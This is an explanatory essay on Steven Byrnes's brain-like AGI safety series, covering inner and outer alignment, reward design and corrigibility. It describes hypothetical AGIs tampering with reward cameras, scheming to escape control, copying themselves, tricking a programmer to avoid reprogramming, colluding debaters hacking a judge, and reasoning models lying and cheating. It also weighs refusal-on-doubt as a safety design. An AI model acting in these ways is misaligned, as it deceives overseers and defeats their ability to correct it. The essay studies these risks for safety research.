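# Inner and outer alignment in Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI safety

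## What do inner and outer alignment mean for a brain-like AGI?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals are the ones their designers intended. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) is a series of fifteen posts on that problem by Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as "a physicist turned AI safety researcher". The series is about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do any intellectual work people can do, and would learn and make decisions on the same principles as the human brain. Posts 2 to 7 set out a theory of the brain, and Posts 8 to 15 apply it to safety. Byrnes finished the series in May 2022 and wrote in his announcement, *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, that it was as long as a 300-page book and that the last post contained seven open problems. He has revised the series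 several times since, most thoroughly in January 2026, when he added an eighth open problem, the design of reward functions, and moved a footnote on the meaning of "alignment" into the main text of Post 10.

### The assumed design

Byrnes builds on a division of the brain from the series's third post, *Two subsystems* (2022). He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The genome fixes most of its circuits, which produce innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In his account, human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms but learn different things because the human brainstem rewards high social status, for example,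 while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified. He expects Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim about the cortex, and he presents his account of motivation as his own current belief, with no neuroscience consensus behind it.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem. Its most important component is the reward function, the code that calculates how well things are going for the agent. Byrnes expects programmers to include whatever general intelligence requires, perhaps a curiosity drive, and then add whatever suits their purposes, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. Human social instincts would be missing unless somebody worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. He therefore thinks that, by default, the AGI would learn like a brain but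 have thoroughly non-human motives.

Decisions in this design run as a loop that starts with the Thought Generator, the learned part that uses the agent's world-model (its store of concepts and predictions about the world). The Thought Generator produces a thought, such as a plan to walk to a bakery and eat a slice of cake. The thought then goes to perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, and each predicts one signal that the Steering Subsystem will emit as a result, such as a sweet taste, a release of cortisol, or goosebumps. The Thought Assessor that matters most for alignment is the value function, which predicts valence, the overall positive or negative value of the thought.

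A hard-wired circuit can react to sugar on the tongue, but it has no access to abstract concepts like debt or popularity, which exist only in the learned part of the brain. The Thought Assessors solve this problem by translating any thought, however abstract, into a fixed list of predicted quantities that the hard-wired circuits can use.

The Steering Subsystem combines the predictions with its own information about things like pain and hunger to set the actual valence. Often it just adopts the value function's guess, but at other times it uses the reward function to override that guess. For example, an animal short of salt may be in a situation that its value function rates as bad, but the Steering Subsystem can still mark the situation as promising if another Thought Assessor predicts a taste of salt. A thought with positive valence persists, calls up further thoughts and directs action,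 while the Thought Generator replaces a thought with negative valence.

When the actual valence differs from the value function's guess, a process called credit assignment corrects the value function, giving credit or blame to whatever concepts were active at the time. Someone who enjoys the cake comes to attach positive valence to the idea of eating it. The rule is crude, so someone who wins a prize may end up crediting hard work or a lucky pair of underwear. Byrnes classes the whole system as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and uses a model of the world to predict the results of its plans.

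The agent's wants are therefore made up of concepts in its own world-model. Nobody can like football before having a concept of it, even if they would enjoy the first match they saw. The reward function shapes the valences from which the agent's goals arise, but it is not the agent's goal. For the AGI to share its designer's purpose, the reward function's code has to capture that purpose, and the AGI then has to learn values that match the reward function.

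### Outer, inner and intent alignment

In Post 10, *The technical alignment problem* (2022), Byrnes defines technical alignment as the challenge of building an AGI that actually has the motivations its designers had in mind, by means of suitable code, training environments and so on. The definition leaves open what those motivations should be. He contrasts it with three narrower definitions, each of which builds in an answer:

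- The AGI tries, at any moment, to do what its human supervisor wants it to be trying to do. Byrnes associates this with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's version of corrigibility.
- The AGI shares the values of its supervisor, an aim he calls "ambitious value learning".
- The AGI shares the collective values of humanity, an aim he calls "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".

Byrnes stays neutral because he considers the right motivation an open question. An AGI that wanted only to design a better solar cell, and could do so without seizing power, would fit none of the three, but he would still call it aligned. His neutrality also means that an AGI built by maniacs to kill everyone would count as aligned if it shared their goal. Byrnes accepts this and leaves the problem of malicious designers out of the series.

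Byrnes divides the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with the designer's intentions, so the Steering Subsystem gives higher rewards when the AGI is doing what the designer intended and lower rewards when it is not. Inner alignment means that the value function agrees with the reward function, so the valence of a plan reflects the reward that carrying it out would bring. An AGI with both has intent alignment, meaning that it is trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do.

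Byrnes gives these definitions in words, so the symbols here are not his. Let U(p) be how much the designer would want the AGI to carry out a plan p, R(p) the reward that the plan would bring, and V(p) the value function's estimate of that reward. Outer alignment means that R tracks U, and inner alignment means that V tracks R. If both hold, V tracks U. When the AGI considers a plan it has never tried, it must rely mostly on V to judge the plan.

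Suppose that a company builds a household cleaning agent and rewards it through a camera. The code pays for a floor that looks clear, and it deducts heavily if the camera records the owner's belongings going into the bin. With invented numbers, three plans might come out as follows:

| Plan | U (intended worth) | R (reward) | V (learned estimate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | Aligned |
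| Hide the mess under a rug | −5 | 10 | 10 | Outer failure |
| Throw away the owner's papers (never tried) | −20 | −20 | 8 | Inner failure |

When the agent hides the mess, its value function is accurate, but the code is wrong because it rewards a floor that looks clean. Experience reinforces this outer failure, since each reward confirms the agent's estimate. The papers are a case of inner failure. The code is right, but the agent overvalues the plan because it resembles the many occasions when clearing away old newspapers earned a reward. After one attempt, credit assignment would start lowering that value towards −20, but the owner would already have lost the papers. Experience can therefore correct an inner failure, at least where the agent survives the mistake and does not resist the correction.

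Outer and inner alignment together are sufficient for intent alignment, but not strictly necessary. A cleaning agent that had never discovered that hiding the mess earns reward, and valued that plan at −5, would have a less accurate value function than one that had, but would behave better. Similarly, Byrnes would rather the value function stayed wrong about wireheading, an agent's tampering with its own reward signal. He also warns that the boundary between outer and inner alignment can blur if the reward function depends on the agent's thoughts as well as on its behaviour and the state of the world. In a footnote, he concedes that the designer's intention, U, can be vague or even incoherent, in which case there may be no fact about whether the reward function matches it. He calls this a serious issue but largely leaves it aside.

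### An older use of the same words

Byrnes took the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which uses them for a different picture of how AGI might arise, in which an outer algorithm searches for an inner one. The outer algorithm might be gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, and the inner algorithm is then the trained model. Evolution is the biological parallel, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the human brain as the inner one. In this picture, inner alignment means that the trained model's goal matches the objective of the outer algorithm that produced it.

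In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay that predates the series, Byrnes argues that humans are unlikely to create AGI the way evolution created human intelligence. He proposes another parallel, called "genome = code". The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train an agent, such as one that plays PacMan. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained agent. The engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code.

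The same fact can be an inner failure in one usage and an outer failure in the other. For example, the human appetite for sugar does little for anyone's reproductive success where sweets are cheap. If evolution is the outer process, this appetite is an inner failure, because selection favoured reproduction but produced brains that want something else. In Byrnes's scheme, if evolution stands in for the designer, the appetite is an outer failure, because the innate drive itself departs from the designer's aim. An inner failure in his sense has to arise within a single life, as when a person eagerly pursues something that turns out to bring no satisfaction.

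His case for the "genome = code" picture rests partly on precedent. People, not automated searches, invented the well-known learning algorithms, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds instead of breeding flying machines over many generations. He adds that automated search is best at producing programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and are based on fairly simple principles. He grants that GPT-3, an early large language model, is an awkward case because training produced a model that in some sense learns from the text it is given, but he doubts that this type of learning would suffice for AGI. These are reasons to expect one path, but they are far from ruling out the other. Byrnes says that he could be wrong, and that he has no idea which of the two would make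 a safe AGI easier to build.

The definitions of inner and outer alignment refer to a reward function, and where that function is found depends on how the AGI is developed. If engineers write the reward function, outer alignment is a question about source code that people can read and edit. If a search instead produces a learning algorithm and a reward function tangled together in one black box, the programmers might not even know that the box contains a reward function.

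In April 2025, Byrnes added a note to Post 10 that other researchers use the newer terms "specification gaming" for outer failures and "goal misgeneralization" for inner failures. He treats these as near-synonyms of his own terms, without claiming an exact match. The cleaning agent that hides the mess is an example of specification gaming. The one that bins the papers is an example of goal misgeneralization, because it applies a learned preference for clearing paper in a case where that preference no longer fits.

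### Alignment and safety

Alignment concerns what an AGI is trying to do, while safety, as Byrnes uses the word, concerns what it does. An AGI is safe if its behaviour leads to no catastrophic accident, as judged by its designers. Deliberate misuse does not count as an accident, just as the safety of nuclear weapons does not cover an authorised launch.

An AGI can be aligned without being safe. In an example Byrnes borrows from the researcher John Wentworth, people ask an AGI to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the design also makes nuclear weapons easier to build. The AGI does just what they wanted, but the result could still be a disaster. Byrnes is modestly optimistic about such cases, because designers with a sincerely helpful AGI could ask it to help them work out what to request.

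Safety without alignment is also possible. Engineers could run a dangerous AGI in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, cut the power after a set time and incinerate the box unopened. But nobody would fund that, and once people read the AGI's answers and act on them, it can affect the world through them. Byrnes sees similar problems with other ways around alignment. An AGI that knew only mathematics, and had no idea that humans exist, might prove interesting theorems but could do little about the dangerous AGI that some other group will build in the meantime. He makes the same objection to AI that works as a passive tool, and a brain-like AGI is an agent by definition anyway. He thinks a limit on the AGI's impact on the world could work only if the AGI wants to respect it, so engineers would have to instill that motivation too.

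The argument is strong against boxes that nobody may open. Against weaker but useful systems, it assumes that a careless competitor is close behind, which is more a forecast about companies and governments than a result about algorithms. It is also weaker against "AI control", a programme from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for getting useful work out of a possibly misaligned system under tight restrictions and checks. Byrnes doubts that this approach would work for brain-like AGI because he thinks it relies on features of today's language models, but he says he may be wrong and supports the work. He concludes that alignment is not strictly necessary or sufficient for safety, but that for brain-like AGI it comes very close to being both.

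Byrnes does see a more limited use for boxes early in training. The value function of a brain-like AGI starts out random, so its motivations will be unpredictable for some time, whatever its designers intend. He would therefore keep the AGI in a secure sandbox until training has made it corrigible, meaning that it wants humans to stay informed, in control and able to switch it off.

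## Why is each half hard, and why would failure be dangerous?

Making an AGI corrigible before it leaves the sandbox is itself an alignment problem, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to solve it. In *The technical alignment problem*, he goes through the obstacles, starting with one that affects both halves.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, people who optimise a measure of what they want get plenty of whatever it captures, at the expense of everything else they value. Byrnes illustrates this with the story of a Soviet shoe factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, and so made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. In AI, one program learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game, and an automated search for image classifiers found one that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Byrnes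 sees no principled difference between exploiting a loophole and finding a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of, so he expects any system built to find clever solutions to find loopholes too.

Byrnes agrees that a smarter AI would presumably know what its designers meant, but he thinks that an AGI could understand an intention without adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity, explain that they meant people to eat their own children, and offer to correct the mistake. People would understand what the aliens intended but would fight them anyway.

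Designers could try to make the AGI want to do what they mean, but they would have to write code that produces this desire, and computers follow code literally. Suppose they reward the AGI whenever a supervisor presses a button to show approval. The AGI might come to want the button pressed, and torture people until they press it. An AGI that already wanted to do what people mean would adopt new goals on request, but the designers have to start without one.

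### From an ethics book to reward code

Byrnes imagines a team that has written a 700-page philosophy book about how it wants an AGI to act. For outer alignment, the team must turn the book into code that outputs a reward, and he thinks nobody has any idea how to do this. Researchers have instead looked for goals that are easier to score and, they hope, safe.

In one such proposal, AI safety via debate, two copies of an AGI argue for opposite answers to a question, and the winner gets a reward of +1. This trains the AGI to argue for wrong answers, which seems perverse, but a program can easily reward a win, and nobody knows how to reward the right answer to a question that no human can answer. Designers could instead train the AGI on questions they can answer, but it might learn to give whatever answer people will believe.

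The hope is that the debater with the right answer will usually win, and that two competing copies of an AI will keep each other in check. Byrnes doubts the second part. One copy might think of a way to hack the other during the debate, or both might hack the judge so that both collect the reward. Rewarding the winner also doesn't guarantee that either copy wants to win. If they want something else, they probably want the same thing and can work together to get it.

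*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-4, challenges the idea that nobody can put human values into a machine by arguing that developers will soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". The essay grants that this wouldn't make an AI care about the answers. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes considers using a trained judge of good and bad behaviour as the reward function, and raises the further objection that a powerful learner would find strange cases that the judge mistakenly scores highly. So language models have probably made it much easier to apply human values to ordinary cases, but a reward function also has to stay accurate when an agent is looking for its errors.

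Some outer failures could come from rewards that programmers include on purpose. An AGI may need a curiosity drive to become capable, but an AGI curious enough about the digits of π might wipe out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate more of them. Byrnes thinks programmers could turn the drive off once the AGI is intelligent enough, without making it less capable. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, while working with AGIs that could be trying to deceive them.

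### What an AGI learns from its rewards

Even if the reward code is perfect, it can only correct the value function on plans the AGI has tried. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards but differ on untried plans. An AGI that loses reward whenever its supervisors catch it lying might learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. A value function that assigns high value to reward itself fits any history, and it favours wireheading. Byrnes considers this ambiguity especially serious because intelligence consists largely of having new ideas. The value function can only evaluate a new idea by matching parts of it to old ones, so it is least reliable on the AGI's most inventive ideas.

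An AGI that keeps learning will soon correct many of these errors. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes limits the problem to two situations. In one, the agent does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function or building another AGI. In the other, it deliberately avoids the experience that would change its mind, as people avoid an addictive drug so they don't become addicted.

Credit assignment can also go wrong when the AGI mistakes the cause of a reward. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches a man in the stomach, he mistakes her for her twin sister Jessa, and he flinches at Jessa from then on. The AGI may also lack a concept that matches what the reward function measures, and early in training it has no concepts at all.

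A change in the AGI's concepts can later unsettle a goal that it learned correctly, which researchers call an ontological crisis. For example, a person might live to get into heaven and then stop believing that heaven exists. Similarly, an AGI might learn to do what its supervisor wants while it assumes that she has a single, consistent set of wishes. Once it understands that her wishes conflict and depend on the context, the goal no longer has an obvious meaning. Such a crisis could come without warning. After seven years of behaving as intended, an AGI might read a philosophy book and decide that rocks have minds too.

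An AGI may also have wants about its own wants. It might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, which would give it a reason to change itself. Even if it couldn't hack its own code, it could steer credit assignment by choosing its thoughts. Byrnes expects the two levels to usually agree, because an AGI that wants to obey the law will see that continuing to want this leads to obeying the law. But people often have wants they wish they didn't have. He thinks this almost always involves pride or shame about how others see them.

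Training has to keep changing the value function, yet an AGI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent such changes. Byrnes concludes that designers face a "terrifying handoff". At first, the AGI has no corrigible motivation but is too incompetent to interfere with its training. Later it could interfere, so by then it must understand and endorse how people are changing its goals. He doesn't think designers can realistically make interference impossible for a highly intelligent AGI.

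The secure sandbox that Byrnes wants for the early stage doesn't exist yet. He lists designing an easy-to-use one among the open problems at the end of the series and gives it three stars out of five for priority. He explains that he doesn't know enough about the subject to champion it.

### Why the halves do not separate

Suppose that the cleaning agent from the earlier example thinks of tampering with its camera, so that it always reports a spotless floor. With invented numbers again, the plan is worth −50 to the owner (U) but would bring a reward of 100 (R). The outcome depends on the learned estimate (V):

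| Value function | U | R | V | By definition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −50 | 100 | 100 | Inner-aligned | Tampers with the camera |
| Inaccurate | −50 | 100 | −50 | Inner-misaligned | Leaves the camera alone |

A perfectly inner-aligned agent would choose to wirehead, so an agent that behaves well is inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes avoids this dilemma by comparing the value function V with U, which represents what the owner wants, instead of with the reward R. He calls a change to V good if it brings V closer to U, and bad if it moves V further away. Raising V from −50 to 100 would make the agent's prediction of reward exactly right, but it would move V 150 points away from what the owner wants. Designers need to prevent that change, even though it improves inner alignment.

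The code could deduct reward for tampering, but only if it detected the tampering. Byrnes therefore hopes for methods that connect the designer's intentions directly to the AGI's goals, and doesn't expect outer and inner alignment to have unrelated solutions. His main candidate is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, including those for winning at chess or balancing a pole. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is one example, and Byrnes believes human social drives are another.

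In April 2025 he added this distinction to Post 10. Later that year, he argued in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AGIs that scheme, meaning they pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Such an AGI counts as a schemer even if no chance ever comes.

Byrnes starts from the fact that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that get high rewards. An AGI that secretly sent a copy of itself onto the internet would gain a powerful ally, which could buy computing power, hire ghostwriters or blackmail the laboratory. This would help the AGI score well on almost any reward function. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because training often misses effective strategies.

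The rest of his case depends on imperfect supervision. Suppose that an AGI tells 100 lies during training and its supervisors catch 90. A value function that predicts a penalty for every lie is wrong about the ten they miss. One that predicts a penalty only for detectable lies can be right about all 100, provided that the AGI can tell which lies are detectable. Credit assignment corrects errors, so it pushes the AGI towards the second value function. Better supervision narrows the gap in accuracy between the two but does not close it.

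Developers could set traps, giving the AGI apparent chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check, but he doubts that they would change what the AGI wants. In a passage added in December 2025, he points out that a prisoner who is punished for several failed escapes doesn't stop wanting to escape. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, and would still leave if a riot left the gates open. Byrnes also rejects the hope that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Existing programs already learn similar exceptions, such as that PacMan should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

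Byrnes conceded more on the idea that AI assistants could supervise each new AGI, with each generation helping to train the next. In the comments on the essay, he agreed that a reader's counterargument was valid, and he rewrote the passage. In the revised version, he grants that assistants might stop an AGI from drifting too far towards scheming, but he still holds that they would miss some misconduct and that the AGI would learn from what they missed.

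The argument is persuasive about which way imperfect supervision pushes an agent, but weaker on how far, which depends on how often the AGI gets away with something and how well it can predict when it will. Byrnes regards non-behaviorist rewards as the only hope, but he expects many of them to fail too, and he says the essay doesn't explain how the better ones would avoid the problem. He therefore wants a field of reward function design, which he rates four stars out of five, or five for work aimed specifically at alignment. He complains that researchers have always cared more about how to maximise rewards than about what to reward.

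### Why a wrong goal would be dangerous

Byrnes thinks a misaligned AGI would probably be dangerous rather than merely useless, because very different goals give an agent reasons to do the same few things, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining money and influence, and copying itself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Byrnes's example is an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. The Thought Generator proposes letting her. The AGI's world-model predicts that it will then stop working on cancer, which makes a cure less likely, so the thought gets negative valence and the AGI drops it. The Thought Generator next proposes tricking her into leaving it alone. This makes a cure more likely, so the thought gets positive valence, and the AGI works out the details and acts on it. The AGI needs no survival instinct for this, because it protects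 itself in order to cure cancer, much as an exhausted old novelist might stay alive to finish a book.

The danger comes from what Byrnes calls consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead. In his January 2026 rewrite on the subject, he takes a position between two extremes. He objects to building AGIs with no such preferences because designers might fail, and if they succeeded, the AGI would achieve little and a less careful company would overtake them. He also disputes the claim that any powerful AGI will have only such preferences. Humans have a mixture of these and other preferences, and human societies still created language, science and the world economy.

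In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes contrasts this view with the more pessimistic one of researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he notes that a commenter disputes his reading of Yudkowsky. One pessimistic argument is that as an AI reflects on itself, its preferences about the future would gradually crowd out all others. Byrnes replies that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies all their intelligence to being one, rather than treating it as a rule to get around. An AGI might care about honesty in the same way. This makes a safe and capable AGI conceivable, but Byrnes says people still have to work out how to build one.

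### Why engineers could not simply fix the problem

Engineers have built impressive agents despite Goodhart's law because they can train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score points by spinning in circles while on fire, engineers could add rewards for following the course. Byrnes calls this process "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time.

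Fixing bad behavior as it appears stops working once an agent can anticipate the engineers' response. An AGI that expects engineers to correct it can plan for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere, so the engineers would see nothing to fix. Until agents can plan this well, companies could keep producing better demonstrations and higher profits without any progress on alignment.

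Byrnes thinks humans could lose control of an AGI all at once, because people rarely launch a coup until they are fairly confident of winning. But real coups fail, and an overconfident AGI might give itself away early. That would be a valuable warning, but if his argument about traps is right, training the AGI not to try again would mostly teach it to be more careful.

### Do language models already follow intentions?

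Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, usually do what people mean. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues on this evidence that intent alignment is basically happening, because the models remain nice and somewhat naive as they get smarter and developers keep applying more reinforcement learning. The more cautious *How hard a problem is alignment* finds that some earlier worries don't apply to LLMs, but guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and not on course to finish in time.

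Byrnes replied to this objection in a subsection he added to Post 10 in January 2026. He attributes the good behaviour of LLMs to imitation. In pretraining, the main stage of their training, they learn to predict human text, and their predictions then serve as their output, so they write something helpful where people would. A brain-like AGI would learn facts from watching people, but it would copy them only if its rewards made it want to. Cohen and Hutter support part of this reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

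Byrnes uses a partly made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2* to show how much LLMs depend on imitation. The chance that a model produces a correct answer to a hard proof question might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings needed to reach 30%, but the last eight turn a model that almost always fails into one that is often right. Byrnes worries that the final stage of training rewards success by any means and erodes the good behaviour that came from imitation.

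He also thinks that imitation limits discovery. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that if LLMs keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will. If developers find a way to take LLMs that far, he thinks they will have done it by making them pursue goals by any effective means, and the good behaviour will no longer be the default.

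If this supposed limit means that LLMs cannot help find what no human has found, results from late 2026 refute it. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it with other results that AI helped produce within ten days that month, including proofs that separate major algebraic complexity classes.

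Byrnes described a more demanding test in the comments on his February essay, months before these results. Millions of LLMs would be left in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build up new sciences and technologies as humanity did. He thinks LLMs as we know them could not do this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the question, since it solved a problem people had already posed, and mathematical answers can be checked exactly. VentureBeat likewise notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Byrnes hasn't changed his mind. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), published on 4 December, he writes that his main threat model is the same as in 2019 and that the brain's learning algorithm is more powerful than LLMs.

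A commenter on the February essay raised the harder objection that humans invented writing and science, so a really good imitator of humans should be able to do so too, and might keep their social instincts. Byrnes answered that an LLM can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but not how that person learned it, at least not well enough to apply the process to a new field. The record of the past year is a reason not to be too confident in this claim about what training can achieve. If the claim is wrong, his conclusion depends on the other possibility, that the training needed for open-ended discovery would also make LLMs ruthless.

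Current evidence on that point is mixed. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. Early training of this kind used faulty environments that let models succeed by cheating, and he presumes that developers will fix those faults. He doesn't know whether they can ever make models more capable this way without making them behave worse. By contrast, the interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised by how capable the coding agent Claude Code had become while remaining friendly and corrigible. Byrnes expects companies to train away misconduct they can easily see, but an agent that had learned to misbehave only when nobody could catch it would seem just as friendly.

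## Could programmers choose an AGI's goals directly?

The most obvious way to align an AGI is to decide what it should want and then make it want that. Byrnes calls this the "controlled AGI" route, and Post 14 of his series covers the second step. He says he has no good plan for it and doesn't think anyone else does. He is less confident in his opinions in this post than in any others in the series.

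### Scoring the AGI's thoughts

Human Thought Assessors predict things like cortisol and sweet tastes, which would be little use in an AGI, but programmers could choose other predictions. For safety, Byrnes suggests assessors that estimate whether the AGI is being helpful, whether its plan would deceive or hurt anyone, and whether the plan involves tampering with its own code or training. Another would estimate whether an ethical human might plausibly do the same thing. He includes this one because nobody can list every harmful trick in advance, and describing acceptable conduct works more like listing what is allowed than what is banned.

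Other assessors would make predictions about the task, such as whether a plan will lead to a better solar panel. Byrnes thinks a reward based on these assessors alone would obviously be catastrophic. They may also be unnecessary, since a helpful AGI would work on solar panels anyway if its supervisor wanted better ones.

He would add perhaps 30,000 assessors just for monitoring, one for every word in the dictionary. Their output would give programmers a rough idea of what the AGI was thinking about, but it would not affect the reward.

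The code then has to combine the safety and task scores into one number. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad idea, because an enormous score on one measure could make up for terrible scores on the others. Here are two plans for improving a solar panel, with invented scores:

| Plan | Honesty | Harmlessness | Better panel | Sum | At least 5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | Yes |
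| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | No |

Plan B has the higher total, even though it produces a superb panel by deceiving and hurting people. A minimum of 5 on each measure rules B out, however high its panel scores. Byrnes suggests using minimums like this, strongly diminishing returns, or both. The returns do have to diminish strongly, because B still wins by 10 to about 7.9 if the code adds the square roots of the scores. If it adds log₂(1 + score) instead, A wins by 9 to about 6.7, but B would win again if its panel scored more than 511.

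None of these rules helps if the scores are wrong. If the honesty assessor mistakenly gave a deceptive plan a 7, the plan would pass, so a lot depends on how the assessors learn.

### The first-person problem

Byrnes suggests having the AGI watch YouTube videos that people have labelled to show when each assessor should respond. Before sending the AGI out to work, the programmers would turn off the labels and freeze the assessors. The AGI might still need more labelled videos occasionally, because its concepts would keep changing.

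Byrnes uses the term "first-person problem" for the difficulty of turning examples of other people's behaviour into preferences about the AGI's own behaviour. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can teach the AGI what deception is without making it averse to deceiving people itself. An AGI that dislikes being deceptive has a limit on its own conduct, whereas one that dislikes it when people deceive has a goal for the whole world, which it could pursue by taking control of everyone who might lie. Byrnes would congratulate a programmer who built the first kind, but he would tell a programmer who built the second to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone.

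One reader suggested that an AGI that understood deception well would notice its similarity to Alice and conclude that its own deception was bad too. Byrnes replied that there is no contradiction in thinking that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob but that "I" should. An AGI that wanted to follow human norms might draw the reader's conclusion, but designers would then need a way to make it want that.

Another reader proposed showing the AGI labelled videos of itself. This resembles a fallback that Byrnes calls scary, in which the AGI acts and people label its actions. Some of the actions might be dangerous, and the AGI might again learn only to avoid getting caught. In 2024 Byrnes wrote a series on how people form a concept of themselves, partly to solve this problem. He ended up with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

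Byrnes thinks the problem is worth solving, even though he dislikes much of what first-person thinking does to people, such as making them compete for credit and avoid blame. He wants early AGIs to treat harm they have caused as much worse than harm they had nothing to do with. Such an AGI would be cautious and would tend to do nothing when in doubt.

### When the AGI's concepts stop working

Suppose programmers train an assessor to recognise "human flourishing" and reward the AGI for thoughts that activate it. Byrnes thinks this could quite plausibly make the AGI want human flourishing, but he worries about what a very powerful AGI would do next.

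In the AGI's world-model, "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations. No possible future would match it perfectly, so the AGI would look for the closest match it could bring about. It might stop human society from ever changing again, because change would make the match worse. It might wipe people out and run an endless game of *The Sims* instead, if the simulated people matched slightly better than anything it could achieve with real ones. Its concepts might also drift until the frozen assessor responded to something unrelated, like paperclips.

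Byrnes would therefore like the AGI to refine its concepts as it meets edge cases, situations so unfamiliar that its concepts and preferences stop giving clear answers. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "concept extrapolation". This is hard partly because there may be no right answer to learn. In the last post of the series, *Conclusion* (2022), Byrnes asks whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. The answer depends on what "helpful" means, which ordinary examples of helpfulness don't settle.

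He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could at least detect edge cases. For instance, an assessor's output might become very uncertain, or the outputs of different assessors might start to conflict in new ways. The AGI's estimate of a plan might swing between good and bad as it considered different aspects, or its world-model might settle on a very improbable interpretation of events. But these are signs of confusion, and an AGI that was confidently wrong might show none of them.

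The simplest way to handle an edge case is to have the AGI refuse. Whenever the detector goes off, the code could give the thought a negative valence, so the AGI would drop the plan. An AGI that often froze like this would be safe enough, as long as nobody put it in charge of something where freezing is dangerous, such as a burning aeroplane. It could still do useful work, such as designing a safer successor. But if it froze all the time, developers would make it less cautious until it got something done, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

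Another option is a fixed rule under which the detector shuts the AGI down and prints out the state of its neural network. Programmers would then work out what the AGI had been thinking and decide how good the thought was. Byrnes doubts that they would have enough time, staff or tools to keep up. People can look at a picture that an image classifier has trouble labeling, but an AGI's thought may be much harder to show them.

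People can explain difficult thoughts to each other because they use their full intelligence to do so. So perhaps the AGI should want to ask its supervisor when it is unsure, as anyone sincerely trying to help would. It could then get better at spotting edge cases and learn when its supervisor likes to be consulted. But "ask when unsure" is itself a learned goal with its own edge cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question. Byrnes wanted a safeguard that would work even if the AGI's motives were wrong, and this one relies on those motives. He has no better option, and he rates research on edge cases five stars out of five for priority.

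### Do helpful goals correct themselves?

The safeguard might matter less if a helpful AGI would fix its own mistakes. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that corrigible AGIs have "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". He reasoned that an AGI that starts out roughly helpful would want to be helpful in the way people would like, so it would keep adjusting its own preferences in that direction.

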